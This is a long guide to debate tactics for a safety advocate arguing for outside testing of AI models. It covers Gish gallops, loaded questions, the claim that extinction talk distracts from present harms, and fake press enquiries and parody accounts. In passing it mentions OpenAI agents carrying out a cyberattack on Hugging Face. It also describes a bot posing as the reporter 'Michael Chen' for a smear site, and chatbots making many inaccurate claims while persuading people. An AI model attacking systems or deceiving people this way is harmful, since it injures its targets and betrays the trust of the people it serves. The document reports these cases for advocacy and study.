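| AI has no desires, so it has no reason to harm us | Little, because software can do damage without wanting to |
| People can always switch it off | The case becomes much weaker, because someone could stop any failure in time |
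| Nobody can say exactly how AI would cause a catastrophe | Testers have less idea what to look for |
| Experts have wrongly predicted thinking machines since the 1950s | Forecasts deserve less trust, including reassuring ones |
| Experts disagree about the danger | Tests become more useful as a source of evidence |
| The idea comes from science fiction | Nothing |
| Companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products | Their word deserves less trust, which favours outside testers |
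| Earlier panics, such as the millennium bug, came to nothing | Little, since engineers spent years fixing the millennium bug |
| AI already harms people, and attention belongs there | Testers should look for those harms as well |
| China will build it anyway | A law in one country leaves some of the danger in place |
| AI will cure diseases, so delay costs lives | The testing should be quick |

She should answer the objection about the off switch, because it would do the most damage to her case if it were true, and several other objections depend on it. If people could always stop a model in time, its goals and exactly how it might fail would hardly matter. The claim that a model only predicts words is little comfort unless people can stop it.

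She can answer that a switch is useful only to someone who knows when to press it. A fault may do its damage before anyone notices, and a company that loses money for every hour its model is off has a reason to wait. Outside tests can find the fault while switching the model off is still cheap. She doesn't have to prove that the switch would fail. If her opponent replies that the company's own tests would give enough warning, they will be discussing the subject of the bill.

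Which objection matters most depends on the proposal. If the bill would halt development of new models, the objections about China and cures would be much more serious, and an answer about the off switch would not address them.

Suppose she follows the advice to pick a weak claim and answers the one about science fiction. She says, correctly, that a film about killer robots is not evidence either way about real software. Her opponent agrees, drops the point, and asks again why nobody could switch the AI off. Listeners have heard her spend ninety seconds on the easiest of the twelve objections, and they may reasonably conclude that she was avoiding the hard one. Hasan's advice makes more sense against a speaker who invents things, because exposing one invention gives the audience a reason to doubt the others. Most of the objections in the table have sincere, well-informed supporters, so refuting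 the silliest does not discredit the rest.

She could use the first fifteen seconds of her three minutes to describe what he did, without accusing him of anything: "That was twelve objections in three minutes. I'll take the one that matters most for this bill." She could then spend two minutes on the off switch, including an example, and fifteen seconds telling listeners where to find written answers to the other eleven objections. In the last thirty seconds, she could ask the host to give the next round to a single question.

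She has to write those answers beforehand. The same objections keep coming up, so she can reuse a single page of answers. If the page takes her twelve hours to write and she uses it in fifty arguments, she spends less than fifteen minutes on each. The page should answer each objection separately, in about a paragraph.

There is little direct evidence on whether announcing that someone is using a persuasive technique weakens it. The closest is probably Schmid and Betsch's work on technique rebuttal. Experiments with chatbots have had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI model argue with Americans about conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell about as much among those warned that the AI would try to change their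 minds as among those who were not. Perhaps a warning does less when the persuader has good evidence. Neither experiment involved a person interrupting a Gish gallop.

### Whether to answer volume with volume

The tester could also make twelve claims of her own. The largest study of how a mass of claims affects opinions is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers told each model which side to argue on one of 707 issues and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing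 to moral values or supplying facts and evidence.

Using facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be persuasive. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. People who had talked to one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept roughly two-fifths of the change a month later.

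Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Telling it to use facts therefore raised the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about two to nine or ten.

But the inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up facts, it became no more persuasive. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. This fits Scott's description of the Gish gallop as a flood of information "accurate or not", quoted by NCSE, the science-education group she used to run.

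These results show how a mass of claims affects people who hear only one side, since no opponent was there to answer. The researchers assigned strategies rather than claims, so the instruction to use facts may have improved the arguments in other ways. The models are also old. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* gave a newer chatbot the same instructions on 60 of the issues and counted 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the earlier rate. The newer model is the most likely reason, although the comparison was not controlled.

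People can't write arguments as fast as AI can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, but when it was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

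Those debaters had also learned to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation, or 1.6 more. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be chance. If each claim adds 0.3 points, as the earlier study suggests, 1.6 more would add only half a point, too little for this experiment to detect. So a human who packs in more facts may be slightly more persuasive, but not much more.

She may even lose support if the extra claims are poor. Psychologists have found that weak evidence added to strong evidence can lower people's belief in a conclusion, as if they averaged the evidence instead of adding it up. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* notes that this "dilution effect" has appeared in legal and social judgments.

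Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, tested how the number and strength of arguments affect persuasion in four experiments with between 118 and 173 Germans each. In one, young adults read an advertisement for an annual health check and rated the idea from 1 to 5. Those who saw a single strong argument, the early detection of heart disease and similar illnesses, gave an average rating of 3.56. When the advertisement also offered a free video about cholesterol, a glimpse of hospital life and a break from routine, the rating fell to 3.11. When it offered three middling arguments instead, such as tips on diet, the rating rose to 4.07.

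Neither simple averaging nor simple adding explains all of this. Averaging predicts that the middling arguments would also have lowered the rating, and adding predicts that even the feeble ones would have raised it. An argument seems to help if readers find it relevant and hurt if they don't. In three of the four experiments, clearly weak arguments weakened the strong one. In the fourth, the arguments meant to be weak helped, but readers had rated them as middling. The experiments were small and used topics that few people care about, and the weak arguments always came first. Obermaier and Koch also left out false or specious arguments, which a Gish gallop is full of.

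The chatbot and dilution results are compatible if weak claims dilute an argument only when listeners recognize them as weak. Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checks rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and most readers had no quick way to spot the others, but the free cholesterol video was obviously a poor reason for a medical examination. A Gish gallop may therefore weaken the speaker's case with an expert audience and strengthen it with everyone else. This gives Hasan's advice some support, since exposing one ridiculous claim might lower the audience's opinion of the whole list, but none of these experiments tested it.

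In her own speech, the tester should leave out any reason she would be embarrassed to defend by itself. If she adds that AI companies have ugly offices, listeners may take outside testing less seriously.

A good answer doesn't have to be long, either. In two experiments with 2,193 participants, Costello and colleagues found that halving the length of the AI's replies did not noticeably weaken their effect on conspiracy beliefs, and neither did replacing the conversation with one message. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or argument. All the successful versions addressed the participant's stated reasons for the belief. In a Gish gallop, listeners may not share the speaker's twelve reasons, so if the tester has time to answer a second objection, she should choose one that listeners have raised themselves.

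### Formats that limit claims

Changing the format can help more than any reply. Scott turned down formal debates with creationists, in which Gish might talk for 45 minutes or an hour, but she was happy to meet them on radio and television, where she could stop Gish and ask what else should be true if his claim were right. For formal debates, she proposed taking one topic at a time. The creationist would speak for ten minutes, the biologist would answer for five, and the creationist would have two minutes to finish. They would swap roles on the next topic.

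Scott's format helps because it keeps the debate to a single topic. Shorter speeches would not be enough by themselves. At fifteen seconds per claim, a speaker can make forty claims in ten minutes, but an opponent who needs ninety seconds to answer each one can answer only three in five minutes. If all forty claims are about missing fossils, they share a few assumptions, so three good answers may cover most of them. Scott reported that the Institute for Creation Research, Gish's organisation, refused this format every time, which she took as a sign that it would work. The institute may have had other reasons, but the offer is easy to make. The tester can ask the radio host to take one question per round, and forum moderators can ask for one objection per comment.

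The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held the best-known public debate on AI risk before a sold-out hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The speakers debated the very broad question of whether AI research and development poses an existential threat, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. The series' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) records that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute.

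The programme for *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (Munk Debates, 2023) allowed ninety minutes for four speakers, so each had at most twenty-two and a half, before subtracting time for the host and the voting. That is enough to state ninety claims at the galloper's pace, or to answer fifteen properly. Even without a gallop, the speakers could raise more arguments than they had time to answer, because the question contains several others, including whether machines will surpass people, whether people could control them and how soon any of this might happen. One viewer who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark afterwards listed five ways the two sides had talked past each other. Viewers also disagreed about what the arguments had been. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* thought Mitchell had dismissed the danger as "ungrounded speculation" because earlier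 fears proved overblown, but did not think LeCun had used history the same way.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed that AI poses an existential threat and 33% disagreed. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% had changed their opinions by the end, while Global Nerdy, a technology blog, put the sceptics' gain at 4%. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

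If the 3% is the difference between the two votes, more than 3% of the audience may have changed their minds. The result would be the same if 10% had moved one way and 7% the other. The vote also doesn't show which arguments changed people's minds. The organisers would have learned more by holding votes on a series of narrower questions, such as whether people could reliably switch off a dangerous system.

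In *Criticizing the everything machine* (mostlysignssomeportents, 2026), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow accuses the AI industry itself of a Gish gallop, making so many claims about AI's past, present and future that critics can hardly hold a reasonable conversation about it. He describes a call from a radio producer who wanted him to discuss, in thirteen minutes, whether there was a problem with AI governance. Doctorow asked whether the producer meant the oversight of automated decisions, the siting of data centres, workers' say over AI in their jobs, customers' right to refuse AI service, or runaway AI that turns everyone into paperclips. The producer answered, "all of that". A newspaper editor who heard the programme then asked him for 800 words on the same subject that would also cover whether AI is the next Industrial Revolution.

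Doctorow is right about the effect, but it is less clear that this is a Gish gallop. Many companies made these claims over several years, and they could overwhelm their critics without a common plan. His list also includes runaway AI, which safety advocates warn about and many industry groups dismiss, so some of the claims come from the industry's opponents. In his example, the immediate problem was that the producer would not choose a subject. Doctorow asked the right question before going on air, and a guest who gets the same answer can still pick one of the five subjects, explain why it matters most and spend the thirteen minutes on it.

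## Answering questions meant to distract

The producer who wanted Doctorow to cover everything in thirteen minutes probably didn't mean to keep him from making a point. Some questions have that effect whatever the person asking intends. That person may ask again for evidence he has already received, ask something that nobody can answer directly without conceding a falsehood, or bring up a different wrong. The software tester needs a different reply to each. She doesn't have to decide first whether he is acting in bad faith, because the same replies would suit an honest person.

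### Evidence already given

When someone keeps asking for evidence, the tester should answer once, carefully, on her page of prepared answers rather than in a comment, which may disappear under ninety others. After that she can post a link to the answer with a one-sentence summary. The answer should state the claim, give the best evidence with its source, and admit the weakest point.

Suppose that on Tuesday the courteous questioner asks when an AI system has ever attacked anyone without being told to. She answers with a paragraph about the OpenAI agents that carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obsolete credits the incident with starting months of news about AI. She adds that an attack on one company doesn't show that AI could end humanity. On Wednesday he writes that he is still waiting for evidence.

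If she writes a new answer from memory, adds two more incidents and gets a date wrong, he will correct the date and the thread will be about her carelessness. She would do better to reply, "I described the Hugging Face attack here on Tuesday, with sources. If a sentence in it is wrong, tell me which one and I'll fix it." An honest questioner can act on that, and people who have just arrived can see that an answer exists, which they couldn't if she stayed silent.

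He may reply that an attack on one company is far from a catastrophe. This is a new and fair objection, so she shouldn't send the same link again. A link is an answer only if it leads to the paragraph that deals with his question. She can say that she cited the attack as a reason for outside testing, not as a forecast of extinction, and then add that sentence to her page.

### Questions that assume their answer

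A loaded question, such as "Why do you want China to win the AI race?", contains a claim that any direct answer accepts. If the tester says, "I don't, but safety has to come first," listeners will gather that testing means losing to China and that she is willing to lose.

She can find the assumption by rewriting the question as a statement, in this case "outside testing would let China win". Then she can say what is wrong with it and answer the nearest fair question. She might say, "The bill lets companies build whatever they like, as long as outsiders test it before release. That might delay an American model by a few weeks. I think it's worth the wait, though I can see why someone wouldn't." If she stopped after her first sentence, she would sound like a politician who rejects the premise to avoid the subject.

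Sometimes the assumption behind a question is true. If someone asks a supporter of the bill why safety groups take money from the head of an AI company, she should acknowledge that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First and then explain why she still supports the bill.

Answers to questions about violence need the opposite order. If someone asks an advocate when her movement will stop inspiring attacks on AI executives, she should condemn the attacks first and then dispute the word "inspiring". If she starts with the correction, her condemnation sounds conditional.

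Written questions need extra care because the person who sent them can print one sentence of the answer and leave out the rest. If the answer includes "We are not extremists", they can put the word "extremists" in a headline. "We want independent tests before release" avoids this problem and still makes sense when quoted alone.

### A change of subject to another wrong

Someone asks the tester why she never mentions the teenagers whom chatbots have harmed. If she calls this whataboutism, she may be right, but she will sound as if she doesn't care about the teenagers. Replying that extinction would kill them too is worse, because she would then be arguing about which problem is bigger instead of whether outsiders should test models.

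A better reply acknowledges the harm and returns to the bill: "That's a real harm, and I'd support a law against it. This bill is about whether outsiders test models before release, and they could test for that as well. Do you think they should?" The concession has to be specific, or it will sound formulaic. If she knows little about chatbots and children, she can say so and ask what the other person would want testers to look for.

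Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, follows a similar rule. When someone interrupts a discussion of extinction with a present problem, he is happy to talk about that problem and then return to extinction, but he won't say that the present problem matters less. This is partly because comparing the two takes time away from discussing whether extinction is a serious possibility, which is what sceptics and advocates really disagree about.

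Acknowledging present harms probably doesn't lose advocates much support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. But advocates who follow their advice could end up talking about lonely teenagers only to recruit people for another cause, and present-harm critics would be right to resent that.

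The other wrong may also be relevant to the claim. If the bill would take inspectors away from an agency that investigates chatbots, the harm to teenagers is a reason to vote against the bill, and the person who raised it hasn't changed the subject.

### The case that talk of extinction distracts

Present-harm critics make that kind of objection on a larger scale when they say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. The tester can't grant this and move on, because it is an objection to the conversation she is having. The person who says it is often sincere and may be right.

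The best-known version is a June 2023 *Nature* editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay disputing it, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" while serious discussion of actual risks is. Other critics have since added to the case, and the combined case is strong.

Legislators can hold only a limited number of hearings, foundations have fixed budgets, and few newspapers have more than a handful of reporters who understand AI. Researchers have documented how biased decisions, invasions of privacy and fabricated images are hurting people now. Extinction is a forecast that nobody can check until it is too late to matter. If a committee spends its only AI hearing of the spring on extinction, people with evidence of present harm have to wait until autumn to present it.

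Talk of extinction also changes who counts as an expert. People accused of fraud by a welfare office's software are among the best witnesses to whether it makes false accusations, but a committee asking whether a future system might escape human control calls the executives and engineers who are building such systems. The *Nature* editorial complained that a narrow group of technologists was already dominating discussion of the rules. These people also stand to gain from talk of extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use it to look responsible while drawing attention away from the harm their products do, and that politicians use it to cover their own failures. A rule about models that don't exist yet costs a company less this year than a rule about the one it is selling. And if people believe that AI is powerful enough to destroy the world, governments and investors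 may conclude that they should own it.

None of this requires safety advocates to be insincere. The distraction could be a side effect of honest warnings.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Such talk is supposed to have four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the debate, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes anything away from efforts to address present harms.

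Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the funding and the alarm. Executives in other industries were influential too, but they usually played risks down. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They also cite a 2023 analysis that found public interest in AI ethics, and funding for the organisations that work on it, had held steady or grown.

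But they concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, a developer worried about bias might spend its effort cleaning its training data, while one worried about loss of control might think that useless. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute. Its evidence also shows only that present harms kept some attention, and they might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

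The evidence about politicians is out of date as well. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful models, and Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes OpenAI proposing all three as a template for federal law. Legislators have therefore spent time on these risks, but nobody has shown what they would otherwise have done with that time.

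Suppose a committee holds six hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. Then its members start to worry about extinction and give it four hearings a year. If their new interest in AI raises the total to ten, present harms still get six. If it raises the total to only eight, present harms get four, two fewer than before. So to find out whether concern about extinction takes hearings away from present harms, a researcher would need to know how much the total has grown as well as how many hearings were about extinction.

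### The survey experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the narrower claim that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and registered their hypotheses beforehand.

They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

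The headlines about extinction had their intended effect, raising people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. A negative effect would support the critics.

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
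|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years, from 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happen, from 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four will look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the 0.18 rise in February was still significant. The 0.42 fall in May just missed the usual threshold.

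That fall is the study's best evidence for distraction, but it did not recur in June with a larger sample. The simple average of the two experiments is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real. All the other figures in the table point the opposite way. In June, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

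Reading about extinction therefore doesn't seem to make people stop caring about deepfakes. But the participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a legislator with one free afternoon or a foundation with one grant left has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators, foundations or editors. They also measured opinions soon after people had read just five headlines, and many people have read far more since. For example, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, his message had more than 100 million views on X in a day, according to Obsolete.

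The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals, but leaves open whether it affects institutions' agendas, funding, choice of experts and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Both can be true, because voters can keep worrying about a harm that officials have stopped working on.

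Other people have claimed more for the experiments than Hoes did. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

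### Whether the dispute is about status

Byrnes doubts that limited attention is the critics' real concern. He points out that nobody says discussing police incompetence distracts from police corruption, although newspapers have limited space for both. A scandal about one probably makes editors more eager to run stories about the other. Present and future dangers from AI also have common causes. For example, both are harder to prevent because nobody can easily inspect how a large model reaches its output.

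Byrnes suggests that the dispute is about the standing of two groups. Governments that act on the risk of extinction imply that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky were right and people like Timnit Gebru were wrong. Others then listen more to Yudkowsky's side on everything else, including subjects on which Gebru's side has done the work. Byrnes compares this with drug policy. An American on the left might well say that sending troops after drug cartels distracts from treating addiction, because the people who want the troops oppose her on nearly everything. He doesn't think anyone reasons this way consciously.

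A commenter who dislikes the distraction argument and favours cooperation nevertheless told Byrnes that he had misunderstood the critics. The commenter compared them to a police reformer who wakes up to find the newspapers full of stories about officers possessed by demons, because they don't see extinction as a second real problem, like police incompetence. If a reporter asks the reformer about the demons, she will call them a distraction from corruption, even if she feels no rivalry with the people worried about them. Byrnes answered that a reformer who thought of the demon-hunters as allies would be more tactful and would say they were right to be angry with the police. The commenter replied that Gebru has reasons not to see the people worried about extinction as allies, since she thinks they do more harm than good, for example by helping to start OpenAI.

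Another commenter disputed Byrnes's account of how newspapers work, saying that editors assign reporters to subjects, so a technology reporter who writes about extinction is likely to drop another technology story. Byrnes replied that this might be true for a few weeks, but that editors move reporters to a subject when it grows, as they did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Concern about status probably explains some of the bitterness. It fits the grievance, described earlier, that hardly any prominent effective altruists supported Gebru when she lost her job. This explanation is less useful as a reply. If a critic says that a committee has cancelled a hearing on biased software, telling him that he is really worried about his group's standing doesn't address whether the hearing was cancelled. Byrnes also underrates the literal argument. Newspapers can add pages and reporters, but a two-hour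 hearing with five witnesses can't grow, so an executive invited to discuss extinction takes a place that somebody else could have had.

His practical advice is good even for people who reject his explanation. He asks safety advocates never to propose work on extinction "instead of" work on present harms. He also wants them to point out that the two camps overlap. Tristan Harris, who campaigns against social media's harms, takes the risk of extinction seriously, while the technology investor Marc Andreessen dismisses it. The debate therefore doesn't divide neatly between the technology industry and its critics.

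Suppose a man in the comment thread tells the tester that her bill is part of the distraction. If she replies that a study of 10,800 people has disproved this, he can correctly answer that it was a survey about headlines. She should say, "It might be. Is there a bill or a hearing that this one is holding up?" If he can't name one, she can explain what outside testers would do about the harms he cares about. If he says that the same committee has shelved a bill on automated hiring, she ought to act on that. She could write to the committee in support of both bills, or ask her own bill's sponsor to require tests for bias.

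### "Michael Chen" of The Wire by Acutus

The bot that wrote to Encode used the name Michael Chen. In April 2026 it emailed Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, to ask for a comment on a Tennessee AI bill for an article on a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The email gave the article's full headline, although Chen was supposedly still gathering quotations. The framing was loaded, and Chen offered only written questions and answers. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, who could find no trace of such a reporter.

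PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful models, had also received an email from Chen. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, the email came in February and asked for a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". This is a loaded question, because a spokesperson who explains why the radicalism is escalating, or insists that it is mild, accepts that it exists.

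Johnston's evidence that Chen was software came mostly from the site, which had published 94 articles in less than four months, with no bylines. He ran them all through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It flagged 69% as fully machine-written and another 28% as partly so, and classed the other three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, and Johnston could rely only on Pangram's reputation for very few false alarms. The site's code was better evidence. Anyone with a browser could see it, and it included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a box for questions that the "AI interviewer" should ask, and a notice that interviews "submitted by the agent" would appear there for review.

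The site had also left its editing records open. An automated reviewer listed problems in each article, and someone then marked them as resolved. The median time between the first problem resolved and the last was 44 seconds, and publication followed about ten seconds later. These times don't prove that nobody read the articles, since someone could have done so before marking the first problem as resolved. But the automated reviewer rated 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and the operators published them anyway.

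At least one expert believed the site was what it claimed to be. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a group of independent journalists. The article that quoted him was about hiring people for their skills, and it came out eight days before a bill on that subject went to the floor of the House of Representatives.

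The site's questions could do damage even if nobody answered them. One article attacked John Sherman, a safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risk. The site said it had contacted every client of Sherman's video production firm, which has nothing to do with the podcast, and asked whether they knew of his remarks and planned to keep working with him. It also named an adviser to his nonprofit and reported that she "did not denounce the calls for violence", though she may just have ignored an email from a stranger.

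Johnston had to infer who was behind the site. Only four posts on X had linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Several articles favoured Novus clients, and one quoted Hynes as an independent source. Novus also lists Targeted Victory as a client, and that firm's chief executive is Zac Moffatt of Leading the Future. Each connection is plausible, but Targeted Victory might have hired Novus for unrelated work, and only about 15% of the articles were about AI.

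Leading the Future said that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge. This confirms part of the chain, but the statement doesn't name the vendor, so it doesn't confirm the role of Novus or Targeted Victory. Johnston also found nothing showing that Leading the Future knew. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) says the denial may be damage control or may be true, because a chain of separate firms lets whoever pays for such work claim ignorance of it. PauseAI went further than the evidence when it wrote that the trail appeared to lead to OpenAI, since the trail stops at the unnamed vendor.

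The site probably didn't change anyone's mind. Plagiarism Today calls it a "dismal failure" with almost no traffic, and by August the site had published nothing since Johnston's article. A reader who commented on that article thought the affair largely inconsequential and said investigators should save their energy for more serious cases. The operators did offer their articles free to other publishers and make the site easy for AI models to read, so the text could have spread beyond the site's few visitors, though nobody has shown that it did. The site certainly reached the people it wrote to, including Fuller, Calvin and Sherman's clients.

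Similar sites are common. The rating company NewsGuard was tracking more than 3,700 domains with AI-generated spam news by August 2026, up from 277 in June 2023. Most have nothing to do with AI policy, but anyone who speaks publicly about AI can expect to hear from a made-up reporter.

### Checking a press enquiry

Before answering a reporter she doesn't know, the tester should look for the outlet's masthead, the list of people who run it. She should then ask a named editor whether the reporter works there, using contact details she has found herself and not those in the email. Finally, she should ask the reporter for a phone call. The Wire by Acutus would have failed the first step because it named no staff, and "Michael Chen" offered no call. The check takes perhaps ten minutes, much less than answering a list of loaded questions.

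Honest reporters sometimes fail parts of this check. Freelancers won't be on any masthead, and one-person newsletters have no editor to ask, so she can ask them for earlier articles and the name of whoever commissioned this one. Many real reporters send written questions because they are busy. A phone call doesn't prove much by itself now that software can hold a conversation, and it is safer for her to call a number she has found independently.

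She can decline to answer, and say why, if the reporter fails the check. If she can't tell, and worries that the article will report her silence, as happened with Sherman's adviser, she can send two sentences she would be happy to see anywhere and post the questions and her full reply on her own page. Passing the check shows only that the reporter is real. A real reporter can still ask her when she stopped supporting extremists, and she will have to reject the question's assumption before she answers.

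## Answering provocation and impersonation

A reporter who asks the tester when she stopped supporting extremists needs an extremist to point to. Some exist, because a cause that warns about the end of humanity will attract some people who threaten others. An opponent can also provoke an ordinary supporter into saying something ugly, or invent a supporter and write the remark himself.

### How the damage happens

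The picture of a burning data centre in the tester's thread, captioned "your move", does little harm by itself, because most people scroll past it. But suppose the campaigner, after two days of answering questions, writes, "Honestly, I can see why people are tempted." Someone screenshots her sentence, crops out the picture and adds the caption "AI safety campaigner defends arson". The man who posted the picture can delete it and start again under another name, but she has used her own, and a legislator's assistant who was going to ring her about the bill may now decide not to.

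An angry reply would suit him just as well, and even a calm one gives the picture more viewers if she quotes it.

Impersonation can work even if she keeps her temper. The operator behind the "worried mother" only needs readers to blame the movement for what he wrote. That is easy because safety advocates are not an organisation, so they can't check whether someone is a member or expel him, as a trade union can. Individual groups can answer more easily. PauseAI doesn't allow its members to do anything illegal, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, so it can point to that rule and say whether the person ever belonged.

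Election campaigners have used impersonation too. 404 Media's *Elon Musk-Funded PAC Supercharges ‘Progress 2028’ Democrat Impersonation Ad Campaign* describes how a super PAC posed as Democrats in advertisements during the 2024 presidential race. It told registered Republicans that Kamala Harris would introduce "mandatory" gun buy-backs and let undocumented immigrants vote, neither of which her campaign supported. A denial on a Democratic website would have reached few of the people who saw the advertisements. The tester has the same problem, because her own followers already know that she doesn't want engineers hurt. She may need to tell the legislator's office directly.

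### "John Doomer" and "Doomers are dumb"

In June 2026 Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who warn about AI, whom their opponents call doomers. "John Doomer" (@JonathanDoomer) posed as one of those people.

Obsolete quotes the two investigators' description of John Doomer's posts. One answered a warning about AI with an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". Another compared Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects and wears their body parts as armour. The account called supporters of AI "assimilated", predicted an AI apocalypse in less than a year, and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies' headquarters to sabotage their data centres' ventilation. According to The Tech Oversight Project, the anonymous accounts also posted personal attacks on legislators and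 advocates, and memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics.

The best evidence for the link is Build American AI's admission that they were "parody meme accounts run by an outside vendor", which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. Leading the Future had also blamed a vendor for the "Michael Chen" emails. The explanation may be true in both cases, but it doesn't show who requested or approved John Doomer's posts.

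The parody defence has some basis, but people on X usually see one post at a time and could easily have missed the joke. Someone who read the whole account might have guessed, because "John Doomer" sounds like a joke name and nobody could stop a data centre by mailing lint to a head office. But "we don't call 911" is a slogan that American gun owners put on signs to warn off burglars, and with a rifle beside it, it looks like a threat. Readers also didn't know that a contractor for an industry group was writing the posts, so they had little reason to suspect that the posts were mocking the people John Doomer claimed to represent.

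Some critics have also overstated the case. The Tech Oversight Project wrote of "false-flag calls for violence", meaning calls made by people posing as their opponents. The rifle is menacing, but none of the posts that Obsolete quotes calls for an attack on a person.

The Tech Oversight Project also says that the content was amplified almost exclusively by affiliates of Leading the Future, who it says include Vlasto and Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. It doesn't say which posts each man shared, and sharing a joke from "Doomers are dumb" is different from sharing a picture of a rifle. Sharing a post also doesn't show that someone knows who runs the account. If hardly anyone outside this circle shared the posts, they probably reached few undecided people, and more of the public may have heard of John Doomer from the exposure of the account than from the account itself.

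Leamer, Build American AI's director, also attacks critics under his own name. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* infers from his posts that part of his job is to make influential critics of AI look bad. The attacks may be unfair, but readers know who is making them and can take his job into account.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In spring 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. By 19 April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting that Lehane and other industry insiders blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". OpenAI had already locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 over a threat, purportedly from a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes building superintelligent AI. Transformer reported at the time that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

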